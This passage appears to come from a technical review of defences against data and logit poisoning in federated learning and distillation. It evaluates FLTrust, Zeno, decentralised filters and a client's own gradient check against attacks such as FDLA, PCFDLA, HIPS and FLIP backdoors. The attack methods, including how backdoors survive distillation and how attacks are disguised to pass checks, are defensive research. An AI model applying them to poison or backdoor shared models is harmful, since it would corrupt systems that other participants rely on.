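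Cao and colleagues also tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, removing one part at a time. Without clipping negative cosines to zero, error was 28% with no attacker and 90% under the untargeted attacks. Without rescaling, the untargeted attacks had little effect, but the scaled backdoor attack raised ordinary error to 94%. Shortening only the updates that were longer than the server's gave 6% error throughout, nearly as good as the 5% to 6% with full rescaling. This is encouraging for a client that only caps the length of $g_{KD}$.

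Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave 21% error, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The server could therefore use them to assess clients' updates even though they were far too few to train a good model. Cao and colleagues varied the number of trusted examples from 50 to 500 on MNIST and found little benefit beyond 100.

The FLTrust paper also proves that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model is bounded for any number of malicious clients. The bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks with the square root of the number of root examples. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. It also assumes that root and client data come from the same distribution, which is false when a distillation client's data is non-IID.

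### When the trusted data is lopsided

FLTrust is weakest when its root dataset doesn't resemble the clients' data. To measure this, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from one class and spread the rest over the other classes. The table shows test error with no attack and under the adaptive attack, for MNIST with non-IID clients and for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a 10% share makes the root dataset balanced.

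| Root examples from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the 60% row for CIFAR-10, the filter raises error by only 3 points when there is no attack but fails badly under attack, so an operator who tuned it without an attack would see almost no warning. The attacker's search also starts to make the attack more effective at this share. On a set of medical images with the same 60% share, the adaptive attack pushed error to 89%, while the attack it started from reached only 20%.

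Those rows matter for a distillation client because it uses its own data as the reference. In these non-IID experiments, Cao and colleagues assigned each image to the group of clients matching its class with probability 0.5, so about half of a typical client's images came from one class. A client that used its own data as the root dataset would therefore fall between the 40% and 60% rows. It might do better than the table suggests if it only needs to perform well on data like its own, but not if it joined to learn classes it lacks.

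In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) raise another, more practical objection to the root dataset. They argue that a server can rarely know how its clients' data is distributed, and that holding validation data may conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Running the check on the client avoids the privacy problem, because the client already has its own labelled data. But a client can't know how the other clients' data is distributed either.

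### Scoring an update by its effect on a loss

Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2019, asks directly what an update would do. The server holds a small validation set and measures its loss $L_v$ before and after a trial step. For a submitted gradient $u$ and step size $\gamma$, the score is

$$L_v(\theta) - L_v(\theta - \gamma u) - \rho\|u\|^2 .$$

The first two terms estimate the fall in loss, and the last, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises long updates. The server ranks all submissions by score, discards a fixed number of the lowest and averages the rest. This number must be at least the number of malicious clients, so someone has to guess in advance how many there are.

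Zeno++ adapts this to training in which updates arrive one at a time, so the server has nothing to rank them against. It replaces the measured fall in loss with the first-order estimate from the previous section. If $g_v$ is the gradient on the validation data, the server accepts $u$ when

$$\gamma\,(g_v\cdot u) - \rho\|u\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how much apparent harm it tolerates. The estimate requires no trial step, and the server can reuse a slightly old $g_v$ for several updates.

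With $g_v = (3, 4)$, $\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the update $(2, 1)$ scores 0.95 and passes, and $(1, -2)$ scores $-0.55$ and fails. The update $(400, -299)$ has a positive cosine with $g_v$ but fails with a score of about $-2{,}494$ because it is so long. Of the server-side methods, Zeno++ is the closest match to a distillation client's problem, since it accepts or rejects a single update using trusted data. Replacing $g_v$ with $g_{loc}$ and $u$ with $g_{KD}$ gives a usable gradient check that also penalizes length.

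*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes loss-based rejection, a method closely related to Zeno. The server computes the validation loss with and without each update and removes the updates that raise it most. According to Cao and colleagues, this way of using trusted data is ineffective in many cases. That raises doubts about the general idea, though it doesn't test Zeno's own scoring rule.

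### When each node is its own reference

The nearest precedents for a client-side check come from decentralised learning, where there is no server and each node receives models directly from its neighbours. A node can't rely on an operator's root dataset, so it checks incoming models against its own model or data.

UBAR filters models by both parameter distance and loss. A node first selects the neighbours whose parameters are closest to its own. Of their models, it keeps those whose loss on a batch of its own training data is no higher than that of its own model. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest loss. It then averages the remaining models, mixes the result with its own parameters and takes a local training step.

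The second stage is very close to what a distillation client would do, except that it tests whole models instead of gradients. It has the same bias, because an honest neighbour that has trained on other classes will probably have a higher loss on this node's data and fail the test. The fallback is risky for a node with only malicious neighbours because it must accept one of them, whereas a distillation client can reject the consensus and continue training locally.

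Self-centred clipping uses no data in its filter. A node with parameters $\theta_i$ looks at the difference between each neighbour's parameters and its own, shortens it to a maximum length $\tau$ if necessary, and adds up the results with fixed weights $w_{ij}$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\theta_j-\theta_i\|}\right)(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

No neighbour can move the node by more than $w_{ij}\tau$ in one round. This is the decentralised version of a length cap. Like the cap, it slows a harmful neighbour down but doesn't check whether the movement is harmful, so small pushes in a consistent direction can add up over many rounds.

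BALANCE rejects distant models instead of clipping them. At round $t$ of $T$, a node accepts a neighbour's model only if

$$\|\theta_i-\theta_j\| \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|\theta_i\| ,$$

and then mixes the average of the accepted models with its own. Here $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how strict the test is at the start. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the node tolerates a difference of 30% of its own model's length at the start and 11% at the end. The limit tightens because honest models should grow more alike as training goes on. With strongly non-IID data they may not, and then the node could end up isolated from honest neighbours.

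All three methods compare parameters, so unlike distillation, they work only if every node has the same architecture. A distillation client can apply the same tests to its own model before and after a distillation phase, but it can't judge each participant separately.

### Recent tests

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust on a model that was already accurate. They trained a small image classifier centrally on ten classes of doodles, reaching 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients with non-IID data then adjusted only its final layer over 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 images from the central training as its root dataset. Malicious clients added a trigger to 20% of their training images and relabelled those images as donuts.

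| Malicious clients | Backdoor success, plain average | Backdoor success, FLTrust | Trust score, honest | Trust score, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% | – | 0.25 |

FLTrust never excluded a client, because all ten had a positive cosine in every round of every run, including those that trained on triggered images. The filter worked by giving malicious clients less weight than honest ones and by equalising the lengths of all clients' updates. A client that only rejected updates with a negative cosine would have accepted all of the poisoned ones.

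This is because most of a malicious client's data was clean, so most of its update pointed the right way. When every client was malicious, FLTrust had no honest update to favour and achieved almost nothing. This last row is probably the best available guide to what a distillation client faces when a backdoor has got into the consensus, since the client then has one contaminated update and nothing to compare it with. Weighting by cosine would help somewhat, but on these figures a poisoned update would still get around half the weight of an honest one.

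Even where FLTrust worked, the backdoor's success rate was still rising, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds with half the clients malicious. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, and their root dataset came from the same distribution as the evaluation set, which favours the defence. Their attackers also did not try to evade FLTrust.

The broadest recent comparison looks only at untargeted attacks. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an attack for compromised devices that can't communicate with one another and don't know which defence the server uses. Across eight test settings with 20% of clients malicious, XFED's stronger version cost FLTrust between 1.8 and 8.8 points of accuracy. They also ran PoisonedFL, a 2025 attack that relies on fake clients and keeps its malicious direction consistent from round to round. The CIFAR-10 results for some of the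 defences were:

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Points lost to XFED | Points lost to PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 76.5 | 62.4 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 67.5 | 8.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.8 | 6.1 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that FLTrust was the most consistent of the defences they tested, and they recommend it wherever someone can collect a root dataset. Across the eight settings, PoisonedFL never lowered FLTrust's accuracy by more than 7.2 points, and the largest drop from any attack was 12.3 points. But FLTrust also lost 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 with no attack, and it was again sensitive to biased root data. On a dataset of customer purchases, raising the root dataset's bias from 0.1 to 0.7 cut accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%.

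These results don't cover attackers who prepare for FLTrust. XFED pushes against the direction of an honest update, which a comparison with a trusted gradient should catch. The study reports no result against FLTrust for the one attack that adapts to the server's rule. It includes PoisonedFL only for comparison with the new attack, and PoisonedFL's own designers might have made it more effective.

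Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, doubt that comparing whole updates can catch a careful backdoor. They argue that an attacker can alter a few parameters without noticeably changing the update's overall direction, and that non-IID data makes honest updates vary so much that malicious ones blend in. Their defence therefore also checks whether the signs of each update's largest entries match the majority of clients. A distillation client could inspect individual entries of $g_{KD}$ too, but it has no majority to compare them with.

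### How evaluations flatter defences

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found six recurring pitfalls in how researchers test them. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, which is so easy that models trained on it resist poisoning without much help. About 40% relied on simple attacks, such as swapping labels. Other pitfalls include using training algorithms that converge slowly, testing only on small groups of clients that all take part in every round, and measuring accuracy in ways that don't suit non-IID data.

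FLTrust's original evaluation avoids the worst of these problems. It covers six datasets and includes an adaptive attack designed against FLTrust itself. However, the tests that removed parts of the method or varied the root dataset's size used only MNIST. This matters because when 60% of the root data came from one class, the adaptive attack produced 13% error on MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10. A client that relied on the MNIST figures would badly overestimate how much bias in its own data the method could tolerate.

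Cao and colleagues also had each client take a single training step per round, which converges more slowly than taking the usual several. With one step, an update is just a gradient, which is probably the easiest case for a cosine comparison. Checking the total change over a long distillation phase would be harder.

The doodle experiment is weaker evidence by the survey's standards because it used ten clients, all of which took part in every round, and its attackers only altered their training data. Mouri and colleagues did better on scale, since some of their tests simulated 50,000 clients, with 500 in each round.

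Tests of defences may assume more attackers than they would face in practice. Researchers usually assume that 20% of clients are malicious, and Mouri and colleagues point out that in a system with a million participants this means controlling 200,000 devices. The assumption is less pessimistic for distillation among a handful of hospitals, where one compromised member out of five is already 20%, or for poisoned public data, which reaches every client without the attacker having to compromise any of them.

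The choice of accuracy measure matters most when clients run the check themselves. FLTrust produces one global model, so a single test score describes it. In federated distillation, each client has its own model and decides which updates to accept. Average accuracy across clients could be high even if those with the most skewed data, whose local gradients are the least reliable for judging updates, accept harmful updates or reject nearly all useful ones.

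## Which falsified predictions does the check stop?

When the public inputs are clean, an attacker can harm a client only by falsifying the predictions on them. The gradient check should catch false predictions that reduce the client's performance on classes in its own data, provided enough participants submit them. It may miss false predictions about classes missing from that data, and can even favour them over correct ones. These expectations are derived, and nobody seems to have measured how well a client's own gradient check works against these attacks, since the studies that introduced them tested other defences or none.

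### How a false prediction changes the gradient

At temperature 1, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the client's logits is $q - \bar p$, the client's probabilities minus the target's, because the loss on a public input is $-\sum_i \bar p_i z_i + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ plus a constant. Roux and colleagues reverse this sign in the proof of their upper bound on attackers' influence. The bound still holds because it depends only on vector lengths, but a client that used the reversed formula in its check would accept the updates it should reject.

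If a share $\alpha$ of the participants lie, the logit gradient splits into two parts:

$$q - \bar p = (q - \bar p_H) + \alpha(\bar p_H - \bar p_B).$$

The first part is the honest update and the second is the effect of the lies.

The network's last layer helps show when falsified predictions cause a conflict. It computes $z = W h(x) + b$ from features $h(x)$. For its parameters, the factor $J(x')J(x)^\top$ that links a private input $x'$ to a public input $x$ is $1 + h(x')\cdot h(x)$ times the identity matrix. Image classifiers usually have non-negative features, so this multiplier is positive and the last layer's inner product has the same sign as $(q(x')-y')\cdot(q(x)-\bar p(x))$. Earlier layers can behave differently, so a calculation with logits alone is only a guide to the sign for the whole network.

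Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and a client predicts $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ both for one of its own cat photos and for a similar public photo. The label's gradient is $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$. An honest consensus of $(0.8, 0.15, 0.05)$ gives a distillation gradient of $(-0.2, 0.15, 0.05)$, and the inner product of the two gradients is 0.13. If a fraction $\alpha$ of participants lie and put all their probability on "ship", the inner product becomes $0.13 - 0.37\alpha$, which is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds 35%. If they all choose "dog" instead, it becomes $0.13 - 0.57\alpha$ and turns negative at 23%. False "dog" predictions conflict more with the label's gradient because the client gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, and the label pushes that down harder than the 0.1 for "ship".

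With a smaller share of dishonest clients, the update passes the check but lowers the local loss by less. At 20%, the false "ship" predictions cut the inner product from 0.13 to 0.056. The update still meets the check's standard because it lowers the local loss. Once the client's predictions match the honest consensus, the honest clients contribute nothing to the inner product, and in this example any share of dishonest clients then makes the update conflict with the client's own gradient. The check may therefore become more sensitive to such false predictions as training continues.

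For a class the client lacks, the result can reverse. Suppose the client has equal numbers of cats and dogs but no ships, and that its predictions for its dog photos are $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. Its average label gradient is then $(-0.05, -0.05, 0.1)$, which lowers the probability of "ship" everywhere. For a public photo of a ship, the client predicts $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ and the honest consensus is $(0.05, 0.05, 0.9)$. If both kinds of private photo resemble the ship equally, the inner product is $-0.12$ for the honest consensus and $-0.12 + 0.135\alpha$ when liars answer "cat". Each additional liar raises the score, and a corrupt server that reports "cat" with certainty passes the check with a score of 0.015. In a real network, a ship's features may overlap little with those of a cat or a dog, which would shrink these numbers towards zero but wouldn't help the client recognise the lie.

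### FDLA and its peak-controlled successor

*Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FDLA, in which malicious clients reorder the values within each prediction before uploading it. The most probable class receives the lowest value, and every other class moves up one rank. A prediction of $(0.8, 0.15, 0.05)$ becomes $(0.05, 0.8, 0.15)$, so the second most probable class appears to be the most probable.

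They tested FDLA on two distillation systems, an early one called FD and FedCache, which caches clients' predictions on the server. The tests used 50 non-IID clients on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With FD, average accuracy on SVHN fell from 78.7% to 71.1%, 65.3% and 58.2% when 10%, 20% and 30% of clients were attackers. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 52.5% to 49.0%, 44.8% and 39.6%. Attackers who uploaded random numbers or zeros did almost as much damage, and at 30% on SVHN the zeros did slightly more.

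Those averages include the attackers' own models, so the drop may be weak evidence of harm to honest clients. If the honest models lost nothing and the attackers' models fell to 10%, the accuracy of guessing, the average with 30% attackers would be 39.8% on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on SVHN, almost exactly the reported figures.

The follow-up by the same group, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, supports that reading. It explains that FDLA attackers also train on their own false answers, and measures the victims separately. In its main tests, FDLA lowered the victims' accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and on CIFAR-10 with FD their accuracy rose slightly. Further tests on SVHN varied the clients' number, data and models, and the largest drop for victims was 2.4 points. But the average accuracy over all models also barely changed, so the new experiments did not reproduce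 the original drop.

In the new attack, PCFDLA, attackers train their own models normally and falsify only the predictions they upload. They set the value for the second most likely class to a chosen $S$ and the values for all other classes, including the correct one, to $-S$. The attack substantially reduced the victims' accuracy.

| Data and system | No attack | 10% attackers | 20% attackers | 30% attackers |
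|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, FD | 66.5% | 58.8% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| SVHN, FedCache | 44.3% | 33.6% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, FD | 56.1% | 53.1% | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FedCache | 53.0% | 39.8% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| CINIC-10, FD | 53.2% | 48.3% | 45.5% | 32.1% |
| CINIC-10, FedCache | 49.4% | 36.1% | 34.8% | 28.0% |

In the first row, the attack did less harm with 30% attackers than with 20%, which is a reason for some caution about single figures. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the share of cat predictions that came out as "deer" rose from 10% to about 21%. The attack also worked when clients used three different architectures, cutting the victims' accuracy on SVHN from 55.5% to 35.6% with 20% attackers.

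The paper calls PCFDLA stealthy because attackers' and victims' models look alike when plotted. This is weak evidence, since the attackers train their models normally and falsify only their uploads. The uploads are easy to spot because $-S$ is not a probability, and a server that required probabilities could reject them.

The gradient check should catch both attacks when enough clients use them. On the cat photo, FDLA's reordering produces a conflict once 26% of participants use it. If the server converts uploads to probabilities before averaging, PCFDLA has the same effect as the dog lie and produces a conflict at 23%. If the server averages raw values instead, a large $S$ lets a smaller group control the consensus, but the conflict also appears at a smaller share.

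These experiments also favour the defender more than FedMD does. Clients predict on their own local data rather than on shared public inputs, and they apply the distillation loss to samples they have labels for. A client could therefore compare the target with the label directly, without computing parameter gradients.

### Shuffled and scaled logits

*Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) describes an attack on systems that do use shared public data. The attackers try to destroy the information in a prediction about which class is most likely and which classes resemble each other. Reversing the signs of all the logits would give the lowest possible cosine similarity to the original, but similar classes would still have similar values, so the information about resemblance would remain.

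The attackers first train a classifier on the public data and average its logits for each class. They sort the values in each average into three groups, from most to least likely, then try 500 random swaps between groups and keep those that mix the groups more thoroughly. Finally, they assign the largest value to the least likely class. This gives them a fixed shuffling rule for each class, which they apply to their logits in every round. They also multiply the shuffled logits by a factor greater than 1 to gain weight in the average.

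The experiments used only MNIST, with 65,000 images divided equally among the clients as private data and 4,000 as public data. They covered FedMD, DS-FL and FedDF. In FedDF, the server averages the clients' parameters and then trains the averaged model to match the clients' mean logits. Yu and colleagues plot the results without giving accuracy figures. With 30% attackers, accuracy dropped substantially in all three systems, though least in FedDF. DS-FL withstood 10% and 20% attackers, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the way it sharpens the consensus.

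The countermeasure runs on the server. For each class, it averages each client's logits into one vector, groups the clients' vectors by similarity, and treats the largest group as honest. It then measures the cosine between each client's vector and the centre of that group, and converts the cosines into weights with a softmax. When 30% of clients were attackers, accuracy returned close to its level without an attack.

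Yu and colleagues argue that a strong attacker's weight approaches zero, but this depends on the softmax temperature. Cosines lie between $-1$ and 1, so at temperature 1 an attacker whose vector points exactly the wrong way still gets 13.5% as much weight as a perfectly typical client. The attacker could more than offset that reduction by multiplying its logits by 8, so the temperature has to be well below 1. The defence also requires honest clients to make similar predictions, which is more likely on evenly divided MNIST than with non-IID data.

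The client's check should catch this attack in the tested setting, because every client holds examples of every digit and the shuffle gives the highest score to the least plausible digit. Scaling the logits would not hide the attack, because the FedMD and DS-FL experiments trained on the mean absolute difference between logits, whose derivative depends only on whether each logit is above or below its target. Exaggerated logits can move the consensus to the other side of a client's logit, but moving it further doesn't make the gradient larger.

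### Attacks that stay within the probability simplex

A server that accepts only probabilities confines attackers to the probability simplex, the set of non-negative vectors that add up to 1. Roux and colleagues argue that this limits the damage because the simplex is bounded and has few dimensions compared with a model's parameters, and because false predictions affect the model only indirectly, through the loss it trains on. They prove that gradient descent on the poisoned loss ends up near a point where the honest loss is flat. The squared length of the honest gradient there is at most about $2\alpha^2C^2$, plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps.

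Under this ceiling, falsified predictions can change $g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD}$ by at most $\sqrt2\,C\alpha\,\|g_{loc}\|$, so they can't turn an honest update into a conflicting one if the honest update's component along the local gradient exceeds $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$. But $C$ may be large, and a bounded attack can still do serious harm.

Roux and colleagues show this with two attacks that maximise the damage within the simplex. In the loss maximisation attack (LMA), the attackers put probability 1 on the class that the average honest prediction rates least likely for each public input. Roux and colleagues prove that no other choice raises the loss more. The class prior attack (CPA) instead uses similarities between classes. If the honest clients predict "ship", the attackers might all answer "dog", the class least similar to it. The researchers take these similarities from a pretrained model, which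 they admit is unrealistic and intend as an upper limit on the attack's strength.

The main experiments used 20 clients, nine of them malicious, with IID data and ten rounds of communication. The table gives final accuracy for plain averaging and three defences. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the predictions, and ExpGuard is Roux and colleagues' proposed defence. Without attackers, accuracy was 80.2% on CINIC-10 and 87.7% on CIFAR-10.

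| Data and attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| CINIC-10, LMA | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| CINIC-10, CPA | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LMA | 73.4% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CPA | 68.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% |

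ExpGuard does better than Cronus and the geometric median because it accumulates evidence about each client across inputs and rounds. The other two treat each public input separately, so a client caught falsifying its prediction on one input isn't penalized on the next. Like Cronus, ExpGuard finds the direction in which predictions vary most, but it uses each client's distance along that direction as an outlier score. It adds up a client's scores over the public dataset to get $\sigma_i$, then multiplies the client's weight by $e^{-\sigma_i}$. The weights carry over from round to round, so clients that consistently falsify their predictions soon have almost no influence. For 100,000 inputs and ten classes, the calculation took 0.08 seconds per round.

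The client's check should also catch LMA and CPA at this share of attackers. With IID data each client holds every class, and both attacks resemble the ship lie, which produced a conflict above 35%. The comparison isn't exact, because in these experiments a server without labelled data does the distilling. The server also starts a new model in every round, because when it kept the same one, inaccurate early predictions held its accuracy down even after the predictions improved. A FedMD client keeps its model throughout, so bad updates it accepts early could have lasting effects.

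Roux and colleagues then designed a way to disguise the attacks, called Hiding in Plain Sight (HIPS). It limits attackers to mixtures of the predictions that honest clients made for the same input. The most damaging mixture is a single honest prediction, so for each input the attackers copy the honest prediction that does the most harm. With HIPS, the two attacks reduced ExpGuard's accuracy on CINIC-10 to about 73%. On CIFAR-100 they reduced it to 49.3% and 46.4%, from 66.8% without attackers. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against HIPS.

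HIPS would probably also pass a client's check. Suppose one honest client gave the cat photo $(0.6, 0.25, 0.15)$ and all the attackers copied it. The inner product would be $0.13 - 0.12\alpha$, which stays positive even if the attackers control the whole consensus. The check only tests whether an update is better than no update, not whether a much better one was available. This test also limits the harm to a client that starts with a good model. The server in these experiments, however, had only the predictions to learn from, so a poorer consensus meant a poorer model.

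### When distillation makes poisoning worse

In other settings, distillation has increased the damage. In *FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), 30 clients sent their parameters to a server, which ran each client's model on unlabelled data that the server held. Ten of the clients were malicious and trained with every label set to 0. The table shows test error on MNIST, where "FedRAD" refers to the paper's full proposed method.

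| Method | No attack, IID | Attack, IID | Attack, strongly non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain parameter averaging | 5.2% | 17.3% | 38.1% |
| FedDF, mean logits | 5.4% | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| FedDF, median logits | 5.5% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| FedRAD | 5.3% | 5.9% | 13.1% |

With IID data, distilling from the mean did much worse than not distilling, although its results varied widely over the five runs. Sturluson and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of unbounded logits, since FedDF applies a softmax only after the average has been distorted. This casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' explanation that the softmax helped FedDF resist their attack.

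Taking the median removed most of the harm. FedRAD also counts how often each client supplies the median logit and uses the counts to weight the clients' parameters. This weighting matters when clients send noisy parameters. With ten such clients and IID data, FedRAD's error was 5.4%, compared with 81.0% for median distillation alone. A server that receives probabilities can't simply take the median for each class, because the results may not add up to 1, as Roux and colleagues show with a small example.

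A gradient check should easily catch a consensus that labels every digit 0, unless the client's own data is mostly zeros. Such a client's local gradient already raises the score for 0, so the distillation update would agree with it.

In *HYDRA-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) studied methods in which clients exchange parameters and also use distillation to keep their local models close to the global one. Increasing the weight on distillation improved accuracy when there was no attacker. When malicious clients had poisoned the global model, it lowered accuracy, often below that of plain federated averaging, because honest clients were learning to imitate the poisoned model. They call this attack amplification, and observed it in two methods, FedNTD and MOON. Their formal argument assumes that the loss rises with the distillation weight under attack, which is what it needs to prove.

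As a remedy, Khan and colleagues reduce the usual distillation weight and add a second distillation loss at an early layer, where a small auxiliary classifier learns to match the global model's output. The client still trains on its own labels. The aim is for the client to learn basic features from the global model without copying its final answers too closely. They report better accuracy under attack and similar accuracy without one.

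Reducing the distillation weight also makes sense for a client with a gradient check, because the combined step then tolerates more conflict between the gradients. The check could also limit the reduction to cases where the gradients disagree. It should work reasonably well against a teacher that is wrong about the client's own classes. FedNTD is harder to check because it distils only the relative scores of classes other than the true one, and a label gives little information about how those should rank.

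### Backdoors from false labels alone

So far the attackers have tried to lower accuracy, which tends to leave traces in the local gradient. A backdoor need not leave such traces, but it seems hard to install through predictions on clean images, because the student never sees the trigger. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) first confirmed that an ordinary backdoor doesn't survive distillation. Their backdoored teacher gave the attacker's answer on 99.8% of triggered images, but a student trained on its predictions for clean images did so on only 0.2%.

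They then designed labels that do transmit the backdoor. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

1. The attacker trains an "expert" model on images that include triggered ones with false labels, and saves its parameters along the way.
2. Starting from a saved point $\theta_k$, the attacker compares the expert's next step, to $\theta_{k+1}$, with the step that the same batch would produce with clean images and adjustable labels, to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise $\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2 / \|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2$, repeating this from many saved points.
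3. The attacker changes the labels of the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class.

Changing the labels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 2% of them, created a backdoor that worked 99.4% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points. A variant for distillation, softFLIP, skips the last step and uses the adjusted probabilities directly. Jha and colleagues report that softFLIP installs backdoors in students that train only on clean images, and that being able to use any probabilities gives it a better trade-off between backdoor success and ordinary accuracy.

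The gradient check could easily miss this. Training on FLIP's labels imitates the steps of a model that learns the ordinary task well, so most of each step should agree with a gradient computed on clean local data. The part that installs the backdoor affects images with a trigger, and the client has no such images to measure it on. For the same reason, malicious clients' updates had a positive cosine in every round of the doodle experiment with FLTrust, although those attackers trained on triggered images.

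Federated distillation makes parts of the attack easier. FLIP works best when the attacker knows the training images, and here they are public. The distillation gradient is also linear in the target probabilities, so at any point in training, finding the probabilities that best reproduce a desired step is a least-squares problem. The attacker would still have to estimate each victim's private parameters, though Jha and colleagues found that FLIP can work with incomplete knowledge of the victim's architecture and training.

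A minority of malicious clients would also struggle to control the labels. If honest clients give the cat photo $(0.8, 0.15, 0.05)$ and the malicious 20% of participants answer "ship", the consensus is $(0.64, 0.12, 0.24)$. The malicious clients can't change the top answer, so they would have to try to hide the backdoor in many smaller shifts. Jha and colleagues' attacker supplied all the labels, so their results don't show whether such shifts would be enough. A corrupt server controls every label and could send softFLIP's probabilities unchanged.

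## How often does a client's own gradient give the wrong answer?

A client's gradient check can often misjudge honest updates. With a batch of 64 examples, it can easily get the sign wrong one time in five. More data reduces that error but doesn't correct mistakes caused by missing classes or mislabelled examples, and can make those mistakes more consistent.

### Sampling noise

Let $u$ be the distillation gradient scaled to length 1. Let $m$ be the component along $u$ of the true local gradient, meaning the average over every example the client might ever draw. Individual examples vary around $m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average over $n$ independent examples varies with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If that average is roughly normal and $m$ is positive, the check gets the sign wrong with probability

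$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $\sigma = 1$ this gives:

| True component $m$ | $n = 64$ | $n = 400$ | $n = 2{,}500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 44% | 34% | 16% |

By symmetry, a client with 64 examples per batch also accepts 21% of harmful updates with a component of $-0.1$. Noise in the public batch doesn't enter the formula, because the client tests the exact update it would apply.

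The formula assumes that the examples are new to the model. After a client has trained to convergence, the gradient on its training examples is close to zero even if the model still makes many errors on new ones, so the client learns little from its sign along $u$. FedMD's clients have already trained to convergence when the first round starts. A client can avoid the problem by reserving some labelled examples for the check, but this leaves less data for training.

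Noise also shrinks the measured cosine. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, models the expected cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient as $c/\sqrt{1+v/B}$, where $B$ is the batch size, $v$ is a noise scale and $c$ is the limit for very large batches. For an unbiased gradient $c$ is 1, so with $v = 1{,}000$ a batch of 64 has an expected cosine of about 0.25. If an update's cosine with the true gradient is 0.2, its measured cosine would be about 0.05, and a client with a threshold of 0.1 would usually reject it. A threshold that works at one batch size may be far too strict at a smaller one.

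### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in magnitude, or 0.001 for a million parameters, and is positive half the time. A threshold of zero therefore accepts about half of all random directions, although they guarantee almost no progress on the local loss. A threshold of 0.01 would reject almost all random directions, but it would also reject useful updates whose cosine is below 0.01.

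Gradients of real tasks can be this close to perpendicular. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained one network to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys, and measured the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at every training step. The cosine averaged $-0.0002$, with a spread of 0.028. If the values were roughly symmetric, a threshold of zero would have accepted about half of the steps. Yet hardness predictions got worse as the number of resistivity samples rose from 5,000 to 25,000, with the share of variation in hardness that the model explained falling from 0.87 to 0.76.

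Even two batches from the same dataset may have nearly perpendicular gradients. With $v = 1{,}000$ and 64 examples in each batch, their expected cosine is about 0.06. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (2024) filters such gradients against one another by cosine, and warns that the filter discards the whole set if the first gradient is perpendicular to the rest.

### How often honest distillation conflicts with the labels

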